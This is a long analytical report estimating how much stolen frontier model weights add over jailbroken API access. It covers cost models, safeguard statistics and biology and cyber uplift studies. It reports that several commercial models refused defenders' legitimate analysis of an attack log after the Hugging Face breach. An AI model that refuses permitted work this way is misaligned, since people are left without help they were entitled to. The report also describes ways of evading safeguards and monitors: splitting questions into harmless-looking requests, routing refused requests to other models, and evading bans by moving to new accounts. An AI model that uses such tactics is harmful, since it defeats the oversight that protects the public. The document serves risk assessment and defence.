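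Bans also set some attackers back less than the formula assumes, because a ban delays their task but may not end it. In May 2026 Anthropic cut off an unauthorised platform that was giving virologists access to Claude, and its operator returned within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. The group searching for flaws saved its records between sessions, so it could resume an interrupted job.

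Stolen keys cause a different problem for the developer, who sees the attacker's requests mixed with those of a genuine customer. The hacktivist's software spread its requests over many keys for this reason. A thief who has the weights needs no accounts, but each of these attackers found a practical way around the same obstacle.

All these cyber operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Stronger safeguards are a likely reason, but Fable 5 had been released less than three months earlier and was offline for part of that time. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

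### Harmful work in harmless-looking pieces

GTG-1002 got past the model's safeguards partly because each request looked legitimate, and researchers have since measured how well this tactic works. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 on biosecurity, along with others on cybersecurity. They then compared asking a strong model directly, using known jailbreaks, and splitting each question into several harmless-looking requests whose answers a weak open-weight model combined.

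| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Spread over harmless-looking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Spreading the question helped most on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. It gave no advantage on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. The gain on GPT-5 is smaller than it appears in the table, because a refusal scores zero on these multiple-choice questions, while guessing among the four options would score 25% on average.

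GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller requests. If each question had needed answers to 12 such requests, the most that Brown and colleagues allowed, the compounding formula would have given a success rate of about 0.02%. The actual rate was much higher because the attacker could do without some of the answers or guess them. The formula fits tasks in which every step is essential, but it underestimates success when there are several routes to the goal, as there usually are in hacking a large network.

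When the strong model was willing to answer a question directly, spreading the question over several requests gave worse results than simply asking it. So the technique raises c but lowers k. Someone with the weights can ask the whole question at once and keep both high.

Brown and colleagues also tested how well a monitor could spot these requests. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the spread-out requests. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. When a larger model looked at each user's 30 most suspicious requests together, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

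A score of 0.86 is not high enough for automatic bans on a service with millions of users. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary users, and that one user in 10,000 is an attacker. Only about one flagged user in 600 would then be an attacker. The developer could use the flags to choose which accounts to review more closely, but those reviews take time. Attackers could also hide their harmful requests among many harmless ones, which sharply increased false alarms in the study, or split the work between accounts.

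Some harmful projects consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's September report describes a company in China that used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps, sending about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. For fraud of this kind, c is close to 1 until someone looks at the operation as a whole.

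### Benchmarks for agents

AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) was an early test of whether models with tools would carry out openly malicious tasks. It is of little use for estimating c today. Brown and colleagues place it among the benchmarks that are too easy to challenge current open-weight models, so a high score is weak evidence of what a frontier model adds. Its tasks are also short. At a p of 1%, an agent finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time, so short tasks can't distinguish a jailbreak that would last 500 steps from one that wouldn't.

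Brown and colleagues' benchmark has harder questions, but it uses at most 12 requests per question, so it doesn't test whether a jailbreak lasts through a long task either. Zhu and colleagues' agent tasks come closer. Their agents dropped the disguise so often that a classifier would have dozens of chances to detect a long task, although the experiment had no live classifier to stop it. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 reportedly worked in multi-step tasks, but the reports don't give the number of steps or how often the safeguards intervened.

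### Long work that the safeguards stopped

Fable 5's safeguards are a serious obstacle to long hacking tasks. If the fallback to Opus 4.8 is on, an agent may be able to continue after a block, but it would be using a weaker model for the steps that need the stronger one. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so the fallback reduces the agent's capability more in a long task than in a short one.

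A narrow jailbreak also helps little with a long task that requires many kinds of restricted behaviour. When the US government ordered the suspension in June, Anthropic said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company said it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the rest through monitoring. An attacker who found a universal jailbreak would still have to evade that monitoring throughout the task.

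Anthropic's September report describes two cases where attackers gave up on the stronger models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to collect Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity to train its own model, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. In the other case, over several weeks and thousands of messages, a researcher planned experiments on a dangerous bird flu virus. Classifiers on the stronger models restricted the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that those models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

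In a third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The drafting took about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the proposed work aimed at weakening a virus, which Anthropic hadn't designed them to stop. Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in such research, and that it needs to check who its users are.

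### Hugging Face's defenders

Safeguards can also block long tasks that people have good reasons to do. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI later disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which were looking for answers to a hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

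The defenders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and didn't have to send the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports a related complaint, that defenders responding to an incident can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or a provider that flags their account.

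This episode is weaker evidence about attackers than it first appears, because the defenders didn't try to jailbreak anything or disguise what they were sending, and they submitted attack material in bulk. An attacker would send less of it at a time and make it look harmless. The episode does show that p can be very high when a long task consists mostly of openly hostile content.

The log also gives an idea of how long a real attack can be. If each of the 17,000 actions had come from a separate request to a guarded model, the chance of getting through without a block would have been only 18%, even with a p of 0.01%. One request can cause several actions, and the work was spread over many agents, so the true number of requests may have been much smaller. But a large intrusion through a guarded API would almost certainly run into some blocks, and its success would depend on how the attacker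 recovered from them.

Attackers can recover from refusals the same way the defenders did, by switching models. The platform that served the virologists automatically sent refused requests to a more permissive competitor. An attacker who does this loses only the difference in capability between the two models on the blocked steps. That difference was small for reading a log, but an attacker who needs an exploit that only a Mythos-class model can write could fail the whole task.

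### A rough range for c

Developers hold most of the data needed to answer this question. Anthropic could use its stored traffic to measure how many steps its classifiers flagged in the runs of banned accounts, how often a retry got through, and how long each account lasted after its first flag. Its reports describe the targets and outcomes of campaigns but don't include these figures. The figures would also leave out campaigns that went unnoticed, which nobody can count. AISI could measure p directly by giving an agent a universal jailbreak and a long task with production safeguards on.

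Without those measurements, the ranges below are judgements. They assume that the attacker already has a working jailbreak.

| Task on a commercial API | Rough c | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few questions | 0.9 to 1 | Few chances for a block |
| An intrusion lasting hours, on a model that doesn't block dual-use cyber requests | 0.6 to 0.9 | Steps look ordinary, and detection has taken days or weeks |
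| The same intrusion on a model guarded like Fable 5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Classifiers check every step and react to exploit work in particular |
| A project lasting months on a model guarded like Fable 5 | Under 0.2 | Developers search stored traffic, ban accounts and patch jailbreaks |

For the expert team considered earlier, with r at 0.7 and k at 0.6 for agent tasks, the jailbroken API yields 0.42 U if nothing interrupts the task. With c at 0.3, it yields 0.13 U. If e is 1.1, this drop raises what the weights add from 0.68 U to 0.97 U. On a weakly guarded service where r and k are both 0.95 and c is 0.8, the API yields 0.72 U and the weights add 0.38 U.

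## What does it cost to run a frontier model from its weights?

Someone running a model from its weights has no rate limit and pays nothing per token, but they pay for machines by the hour, whether the machines are busy or idle. They also need software to serve the model and people to keep it running.

Developers of closed frontier models don't publish their models' sizes, so a worked example has to use an open-weight model and is only a guide. A convenient one is Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral AI released on October 29, 2026, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), of which 52 billion are active for any one token.

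### Memory

At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.05 terabytes. They have to be loaded into the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's B200, a current data-centre GPU, has 192 gigabytes of it, so holding the weights alone takes six.

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks that uses only a few for each token. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, explains that the idle sub-networks still have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. Memory needs therefore depend on the total number of parameters.

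Storing the weights less precisely saves memory. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that a 4-bit version takes up about 610 gigabytes and that Mistral asks for four B200s to run it, though News.at found that every example in the model's documentation uses eight GPUs. Volunteers have compressed the model to about 300 gigabytes. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), Hugging Face confirmed that the model runs on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. That speed is enough for one slow agent. Lautier notes that nobody has published how much quality the heaviest compression loses, so its effect on e is unknown.

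Each conversation also needs memory to store what the model has computed about the text so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives a figure of about 265 megabytes for 8,500 tokens on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters. Agents have much longer conversations. In the recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* uses to test hardware, the median request contained 142,016 input tokens and produced 444. At Epoch AI's rate, that is about 4.6 gigabytes per agent. A server with eight B200s would have about 490 gigabytes left after loading Mistral Large 4 at one byte per parameter, enough for roughly 100 such agents.

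### Speed and rent

To write a token, a server reads the active weights from memory, and it can share much of that work among users whose tokens it writes at the same time. A server with one user therefore costs far more per token than a full one. Mixture-of-experts models need even more simultaneous users to become cheap, according to *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), because different users' tokens use different experts.

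SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* reports measured speeds for 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. One B200 processed 3,449 tokens a second, counting both input and output, when each user received 50 tokens a second. When each user received 150, it processed 485, so a thief who wants fast agents pays about seven times as much per token.

GPU rents have risen steeply. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand price for a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour on October 1. In August, an index cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) put the B200 at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour.

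The cost of a million tokens on a fully busy GPU is

cost = hourly rent × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

The next table assumes that Mistral Large 4 runs as fast as Kimi K2.6. The API price uses the same mix of eight input tokens to one output token, at Mistral's list prices of $0.70 and $2.10 per million.

| Eight B200s at $8.50 an hour each | |
|---|---|
| Rent | $68 an hour, or about $49,000 a month |
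| Most tokens processed | About 2.4 billion a day |
| Cost per million tokens, always busy | $0.68 |
| Cost per million tokens, busy a tenth of the time | $6.85 |
| Price per million tokens on Mistral's API | $0.86 |

SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running Kimi K2.6 at only $0.14 per million tokens because it assumes each GPU costs $1.73 an hour, its estimate for a large cloud company. Few thieves could get GPUs for close to that price.

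### Software, staff and electricity

Free programs such as vLLM can serve open-weight models. A stolen closed model might have a design that these programs don't support, and then the thief's engineers would have to write the missing parts. Even for public models, the quality of the serving software matters a lot. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes part of the gap between older and newer GPUs on that model to nobody working on the software for the older ones. A thief who also took the developer's serving code would avoid most of this problem.

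If the work takes three engineers at $200,000 a year each, they would cost $50,000 a month, about as much as renting the server. A state agency may already employ such people, while a criminal group would have to recruit them and trust them to keep the secret.

Electricity costs much less than renting the machines. NVIDIA claims more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt for Mistral Large 3, the previous model, on one of its large systems. At that rate, a million tokens use about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a cent at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Even if a thief's machines were ten times less efficient, rent would still be a far larger cost, and it usually includes the power.

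Buying the hardware avoids a rental provider who might ask what it is for, but it takes a lot of money up front. In September, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported a Chinese quote of 3.4 million yuan, roughly half a million dollars, for a complete server with H100s, an older GPU. That equals 40 months of the highest rent for the same machine, although it was a single quote. The buyer also needs a room with enough power and cooling, since the cabinets that hold such servers are moving from 7–10 kilowatts to 20 with liquid cooling.

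### The volume at which own hardware is cheaper

Running stolen weights on rented machines becomes cheaper than using an API once the API bill for the same tokens would exceed the rent. If the rent is H per hour and the API price is P per million tokens, the two cost the same at H/P million tokens an hour.

| API the attacker would otherwise pay for | Price per million tokens | Break-even volume for eight B200s | Share of the server's capacity |
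|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, short requests | $0.86 | 1.9 billion a day | 80% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median cost and length of AISI's Zero Energy runs | $2.30 | 710 million a day | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5, short requests | $14.44 | 113 million a day | 5% |

Renting hardware saves little compared with using Mistral's API, because Mistral charges only slightly more than a small operator's costs. Spheron is more pessimistic. It estimates that renting breaks even with Mistral's API at 350 million to 1.6 billion tokens a day and says a single cluster can't process that many. It must have assumed slower machines than the ones SemiAnalysis measured. Although Spheron has an interest in renting out GPUs, it concludes that running a model oneself makes sense for control over data, not for cost.

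The prices of the best closed models leave a wider margin over the cost of running a model. vLLM (2026) claims that serving three large open-weight models costs 14.6 to 106 times less than Claude Opus 5's API price, though this is the software team's own figure and compares different models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that serves its own models, published figures in early 2025 that also show a wide margin. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that a day's GPU rental cost DeepSeek $87,072, while the same tokens would have brought in $562,027 at its full list price. But DeepSeek spread that cost over 776 billion tokens a day, and most thieves would have far less work for their machines, which would raise their cost per token.

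The bottom two rows of the table are also calculated as if the closed models were no larger than Mistral Large 4, but they probably are larger. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 at a 50% gross margin while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's, so if that guess is right, it costs about 3.75 times as much to serve. If a stolen model needed four times the hardware, the rent would be about $196,000 a month and the break-even volume against Fable 5 would rise to 19% of capacity.

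### One agent and a thousand

At API prices, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy costs about $11 an hour for one agent. Renting eight B200s costs $68 an hour even if they run only one agent, so the thief needs to keep about seven agents working around the clock before the server is cheaper than the API. A month's rent on the server would buy about 290 of those runs through the API.

Agents can be cheaper to serve than their token counts suggest, because each request repeats nearly all the text of the one before. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that a server could in theory reuse up to 99.2% of the input for the median request. At Mistral's prices, a median agent request costs about 10 cents without reuse and just over 1 cent with it. A thief would lose much of this saving without serving software that reuses text as well as the developer's does.

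Estimates of the hardware needed to run a thousand agents differ widely. Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) relays a benchmark by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, which found an average of 1.4 coding agents per H200 GPU, from the generation before the B200, and 57.5 per newer GB300. The figures are averages because a single GPU can't hold a model of this size. The table uses Nebius's October prices, with the price of the closely related B300 for the GB300.

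| Hardware | GPUs for 1,000 agents | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H200, from the benchmark | 715 | About $3,900 |
| B200, from the memory estimate of 100 agents per server | 80 | $680 |
| GB300, from the benchmark | 18 | About $170 |

A thousand agents at GPT-6.2 Astra's API prices would cost about $10,900 an hour, so running a model from its weights would be cheaper in all three cases. If the model were four times as large, the H200s would cost more than the API, but the other two options would still cost less. The B200 figure is based only on memory, so the number of GPUs needed could be higher.

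At these prices, a criminal group with money from extortion could rent one server for a few months, although hiring people to run it might be harder. It could run a thousand agents on the newest hardware for about $120,000 a month, if the stolen model were no larger than the open-weight ones. The same thousand agents would cost about $2.8 million a month on H200s. States and large companies could afford either, and they could find the hardware in one place. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* describes Chinese offers of 64 and 256 H200 servers, with eight GPUs in each server. But both offers required five-year contracts, much longer than a stolen model is likely to stay ahead.

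### What the weights don't include

An API customer also gets tools that the developer hosts, such as web search, and agent software built for the model. A thief can replace much of this. For example, Vaughan says that OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, can use a model on the user's own servers. The replacements may work less well, since developers train their models with particular tools, but nobody has published a test with a stolen frontier model.

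The API customer also gets later models, usually by changing one line in their software. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists the December 2025 model as deprecated on October 31, 2026, with Large 4 as the replacement. Improvements can come much faster. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, when Mistral previewed it on October 6, and 41% after three more weeks of training. Someone who had stolen the preview would have had a worse model than the one Mistral then gave away.

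The same applies to dangerous tasks. Someone with a stolen copy of September's GPT-6 Astra could still solve Zero Energy, but would take nearly three times as long as with GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested two months later.

### How long a stolen copy keeps its lead

U shrinks to zero as open-weight models catch up, even though the stolen copy keeps its ability. Epoch AI's comparison suggests a longer lag than the four to six months the NCSC's Haigh estimated. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, scored close to GPT-5 (August 2025) and 8 points below GPT-5.5 (April 2026), so it was about eight months behind.

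Suppose the lead shrinks evenly to zero over L months after the model's release, and the thief has a working copy after d months. The share of the total uplift that remains is then

share = (1 − d/L)²

| Months from release to a working copy (d) | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 39% |

The share falls faster than the time remaining because a thief who starts late has a smaller lead that also lasts less time. Spending a few weeks finding GPUs or repairing the serving software can therefore remove much of the theft's value. A thief who took the model before its public release would start with a larger advantage than the table shows.

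Real leads shrink less evenly than this. An open-weight model may close the gap in a single release, and it may catch up in general ability well before it does in hacking, as Kimi K3's weak results on the simulated attack suggest. A thief could also finish some work in the first month, such as finding one unknown flaw in widely used software. For a year-long project, the thief would need lasting access to the developer's systems to copy each new model as it appears.

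## For which kinds of misuse is the difference largest?

The added uplift from stolen weights depends on the task. The comparison of three tasks below assumes the same attacker for each, the expert team considered earlier. The team has a few weeks, is targeting a model guarded like Fable 5, and has enough hardware to run a stolen copy. The values are illustrative. Most come from the ranges estimated so far, but those for the software search are largely guesses.

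| Task | r | k | c | e | Jailbroken API | Stolen weights | Added uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few technical questions in biology or chemistry | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 U | 1.00 U | 0.40 U |
| An autonomous intrusion lasting hours | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.13 U | 1.05 U | 0.92 U |
| A search for flaws across thousands of programs | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.28 U | 1.30 U | 1.02 U |

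Both k and c are lower for the intrusion because jailbreaks reduce agents' ability more and the classifiers have far more chances to intervene.

The software search falls in between because it consists of thousands of short, separate jobs. A block costs the attacker one program, and a ban leaves them with everything they have already found. So c is the share of the search they finish. With T again the average number of days before the developer finds an attacker, a search that needs t days gets this far:

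c = (T/t) × (1 − exp(−t/T))

If T is three weeks, a month-long search completes 53% of its work on average, and a month-long project that is worthless until finished succeeds only 24% of the time. If T is one day, the search completes about 3%. Setting c to 0.5 therefore assumes slow detection, or an attacker who can open new accounts. Setting e to 1.3 assumes that a thief searches each program several times and finds more each time.

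### Which value matters most

In the next table, one value changes at a time and the others stay as above. Each cell gives the value's range, then the added uplift at each end of that range.

| Value changed | Biology or chemistry questions | Intrusion | Software search |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.5 to 0.9: 0.57 U to 0.23 U | 0.5 to 0.9: 0.96 U to 0.89 U | 0.5 to 0.9: 1.10 U to 0.94 U |
| k | 0.8 to 0.95: 0.47 U to 0.37 U | 0.4 to 0.9: 0.97 U to 0.86 U | 0.6 to 0.95: 1.09 U to 0.97 U |
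| c | 0.9 to 1: 0.43 U to 0.37 U | 0.1 to 0.5: 1.01 U to 0.84 U | 0.2 to 0.8: 1.19 U to 0.85 U |
| e | 0.9 to 1.1: 0.30 U to 0.50 U | 1 to 1.1: 0.87 U to 0.97 U | 1 to 2: 0.72 U to 1.72 U |

For misuse that takes only a few questions, the difference depends mostly on r. A team that already has a working jailbreak would gain only about 0.15 U from the weights, while an amateur who couldn't find one would gain nearly all of U. Fine-tuning also matters if the team has scarce expert data to train on. With e at 1.3, the weights add 0.70 U.

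For an intrusion, c matters most, but changing any one value has little effect, because the product of r, k and c is small. Even with all three at the end of their ranges that most favours the API user, the weights add about 0.65 U. The choice of service makes a bigger difference. On a weakly guarded model, with r and k at 0.95 and c at 0.8, the weights add 0.33 U.

For the software search, e is the value that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. API users can also search a program repeatedly if they can pay for it. Suppose one pass over a program takes 10 million tokens (an invented figure) and the attacker wants to search 5,000 programs. The 50 billion tokens would cost about $720,000 at Fable 5's list price for short requests, or about $115,000 at the average price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs. One rented server of the kind priced earlier could process them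 in three weeks for about $34,000. If the stolen model is four times as large as Mistral Large 4, the job would take four such servers and cost about $136,000. The thief may therefore save a lot of money or none. An e near 2 is plausible only if bans, rather than prices, stop API users from making the extra passes.

### What novices gained in a laboratory

These results are all shares of U, so a large share can still be a small danger. In biology, the best public measurement of U for beginners is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a kind used in gene therapy.

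The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

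| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core sequence, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, as experts and practised forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference on the core sequence could easily be due to chance, and the cell culture result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's lead in cell culture was significant. Those with AI also finished that task about six days earlier and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

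The models ran without safety classifiers, so the AI group had roughly the same access as someone holding the weights, apart from any refusals left in the models. The trial therefore comes close to measuring U without the losses that r, k and c represent. On the core sequence, U was about −1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate or raised it from 6.6% to as much as 17%. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, which would raise 6.6% to 8.7%. This is weaker evidence because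 the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. Its interval is also consistent with AI having no effect.

### What the trial implies for 2026 models

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The models' mistakes were part of what held the participants back. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, since Opus 4.6 scored 97% on a benchmark of similar planning problems in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

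A better model may help less with the other obstacles. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows techniques that are hard to describe in words. Of the people with AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. If novices don't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one, a stronger model may not help them as much as its test scores suggest.

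The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't help novices much in the laboratory, but weak evidence about novices using 2026 models. It can't show what a trained biologist would gain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What experts gain

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 in June 2026 focused on people with more training. Under the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thinks the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic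 judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, though it was less sure about people with existing expertise.

The strongest evidence for the June judgement came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist produced better plans than all the teams with one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams wrote them in 16 hours. With three teams on each side, luck could have produced that ranking even if specialists still had an advantage. The time saved is also an estimate, because no team worked without the model.

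In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates who used the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. But the testers found serious weaknesses in the model. It made arithmetic errors, presented invented figures as confidently as real ones and seldom produced ideas beyond the published literature. In a separate exercise on biological attacks, all five teams produced plans with critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether any of the designs would have worked.

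More expert testers got more out of the model, and Anthropic says performance fell quickly when users guided it badly. U is therefore probably larger for a state laboratory than for an amateur, and a state is also far more likely to be able to steal the weights. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, but repeated that the model could give a malicious actor abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker in biology.

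### Biological research that Anthropic found on its service

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. It didn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, countries and institutions. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

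Two of the five cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers. Another used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research programme and told it to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because it is designed to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

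When the safeguards don't block a request, r, k and c are all close to 1, and stolen weights add almost no ability. They would still add secrecy. CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover these cases partly because Claude runs on the company's own systems. The formula counts secrecy as a benefit only if a ban would have interrupted the work.

The five cases show that state-linked researchers want American models enough to use resellers and disguised accounts. They are weaker evidence of how much the models helped. The help ranged from editing documents to real research assistance, and Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude.

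### Hacking with and without safeguards

Hacking tests can compare the same model with its safeguards on and off. For someone who would otherwise get Fable 5's fallback model, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is a fair estimate of U.

| Test | Mythos 5, no cyber safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed towards an exploit in Chrome's V8 engine (of 16) | 10.75 | 5.56 | 5.19 |
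| Working exploits of Firefox flaws | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| Found a way to crash an open-source program | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
| Gained some control over the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's own test on about 830 entry points in 228 widely used open-source projects. The model got an up-to-date version of each program and no hints about where a flaw might be. Anthropic chose entry points with known crashes, so a random program would probably yield less.

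The gap is much wider for writing exploits than for finding flaws, which changes how the three tasks rank. In the software search, the weights add 1.02 U. If the goal is some control over memory, U is about 14 points, so the weights add about 14 points. If the Firefox test stands for the hardest step of an intrusion, they add 0.92 × 79.6, or about 73 points. By the pooled estimate, novices in the laboratory trial gained about 2 points on the core sequence, and the weights can add little more than that, even for a novice with no chance of finding a jailbreak. These points measure success at different tasks, so they don't show how much harm would follow.

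The public version was also hard to use for hacking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks in tests where nobody tried to get round the safeguards and the fallback was switched off. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test. No other outside tester had found one. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could restart or go back a few steps whenever the classifiers blocked it. On short, simple hacking tasks, Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier public models. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic hadn't seen any jailbreak succeed at the time of launch. These results support a low c for long intrusions, but they come from the company that sells the model.

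The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is less complete. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test and reported no matching runs with them on. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate measures how often the model declines single requests, not how far a public user could get into a network. There is good evidence that the unrestricted model is dangerous, but little about how much of its cyber ability a jailbreak would unlock.

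U is also small when the target is badly defended, because weaker models are enough to attack it. Anthropic describes a campaign in which a criminal linked to the ShinyHunters group stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents weaker than Mythos did nearly all the work. An attacker who wants victims like these has little reason to steal a Mythos-class model.

### Steps outside the model

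Both access routes give an attacker information and software. An attack may also need materials, equipment, practical skill or a way into a particular building or network. Suppose the attacker completes those steps with probability q, and the model doesn't affect q. If V is the model's uplift on everything else, then U = q × V, and

added uplift = (e − r × k × c) × q × V

A low q, the chance that a workable plan survives the physical steps, reduces the benefit of a jailbroken API and of stolen weights by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same but the difference shrinks. Suppose an unrestricted model raises the chance of a workable plan by 20 points, and 0.40 of that, or 8 points, is what stolen weights add beyond a jailbroken API. If only one workable plan in 20 survives the physical steps, the weights add only 0.4 points to the chance of a completed attack.

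In biology, q is probably very low for a novice. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and didn't ask participants to obtain materials, so even the 5–7% who finished the core sequence hadn't shown that they could do it without that support. In Anthropic's exercise on biological attacks, the teams reported the least help with acquiring and producing the agent. A state programme that already has laboratories and trained staff has a much higher q, so planning and analysis, which the model can help with, are more likely to limit its work.

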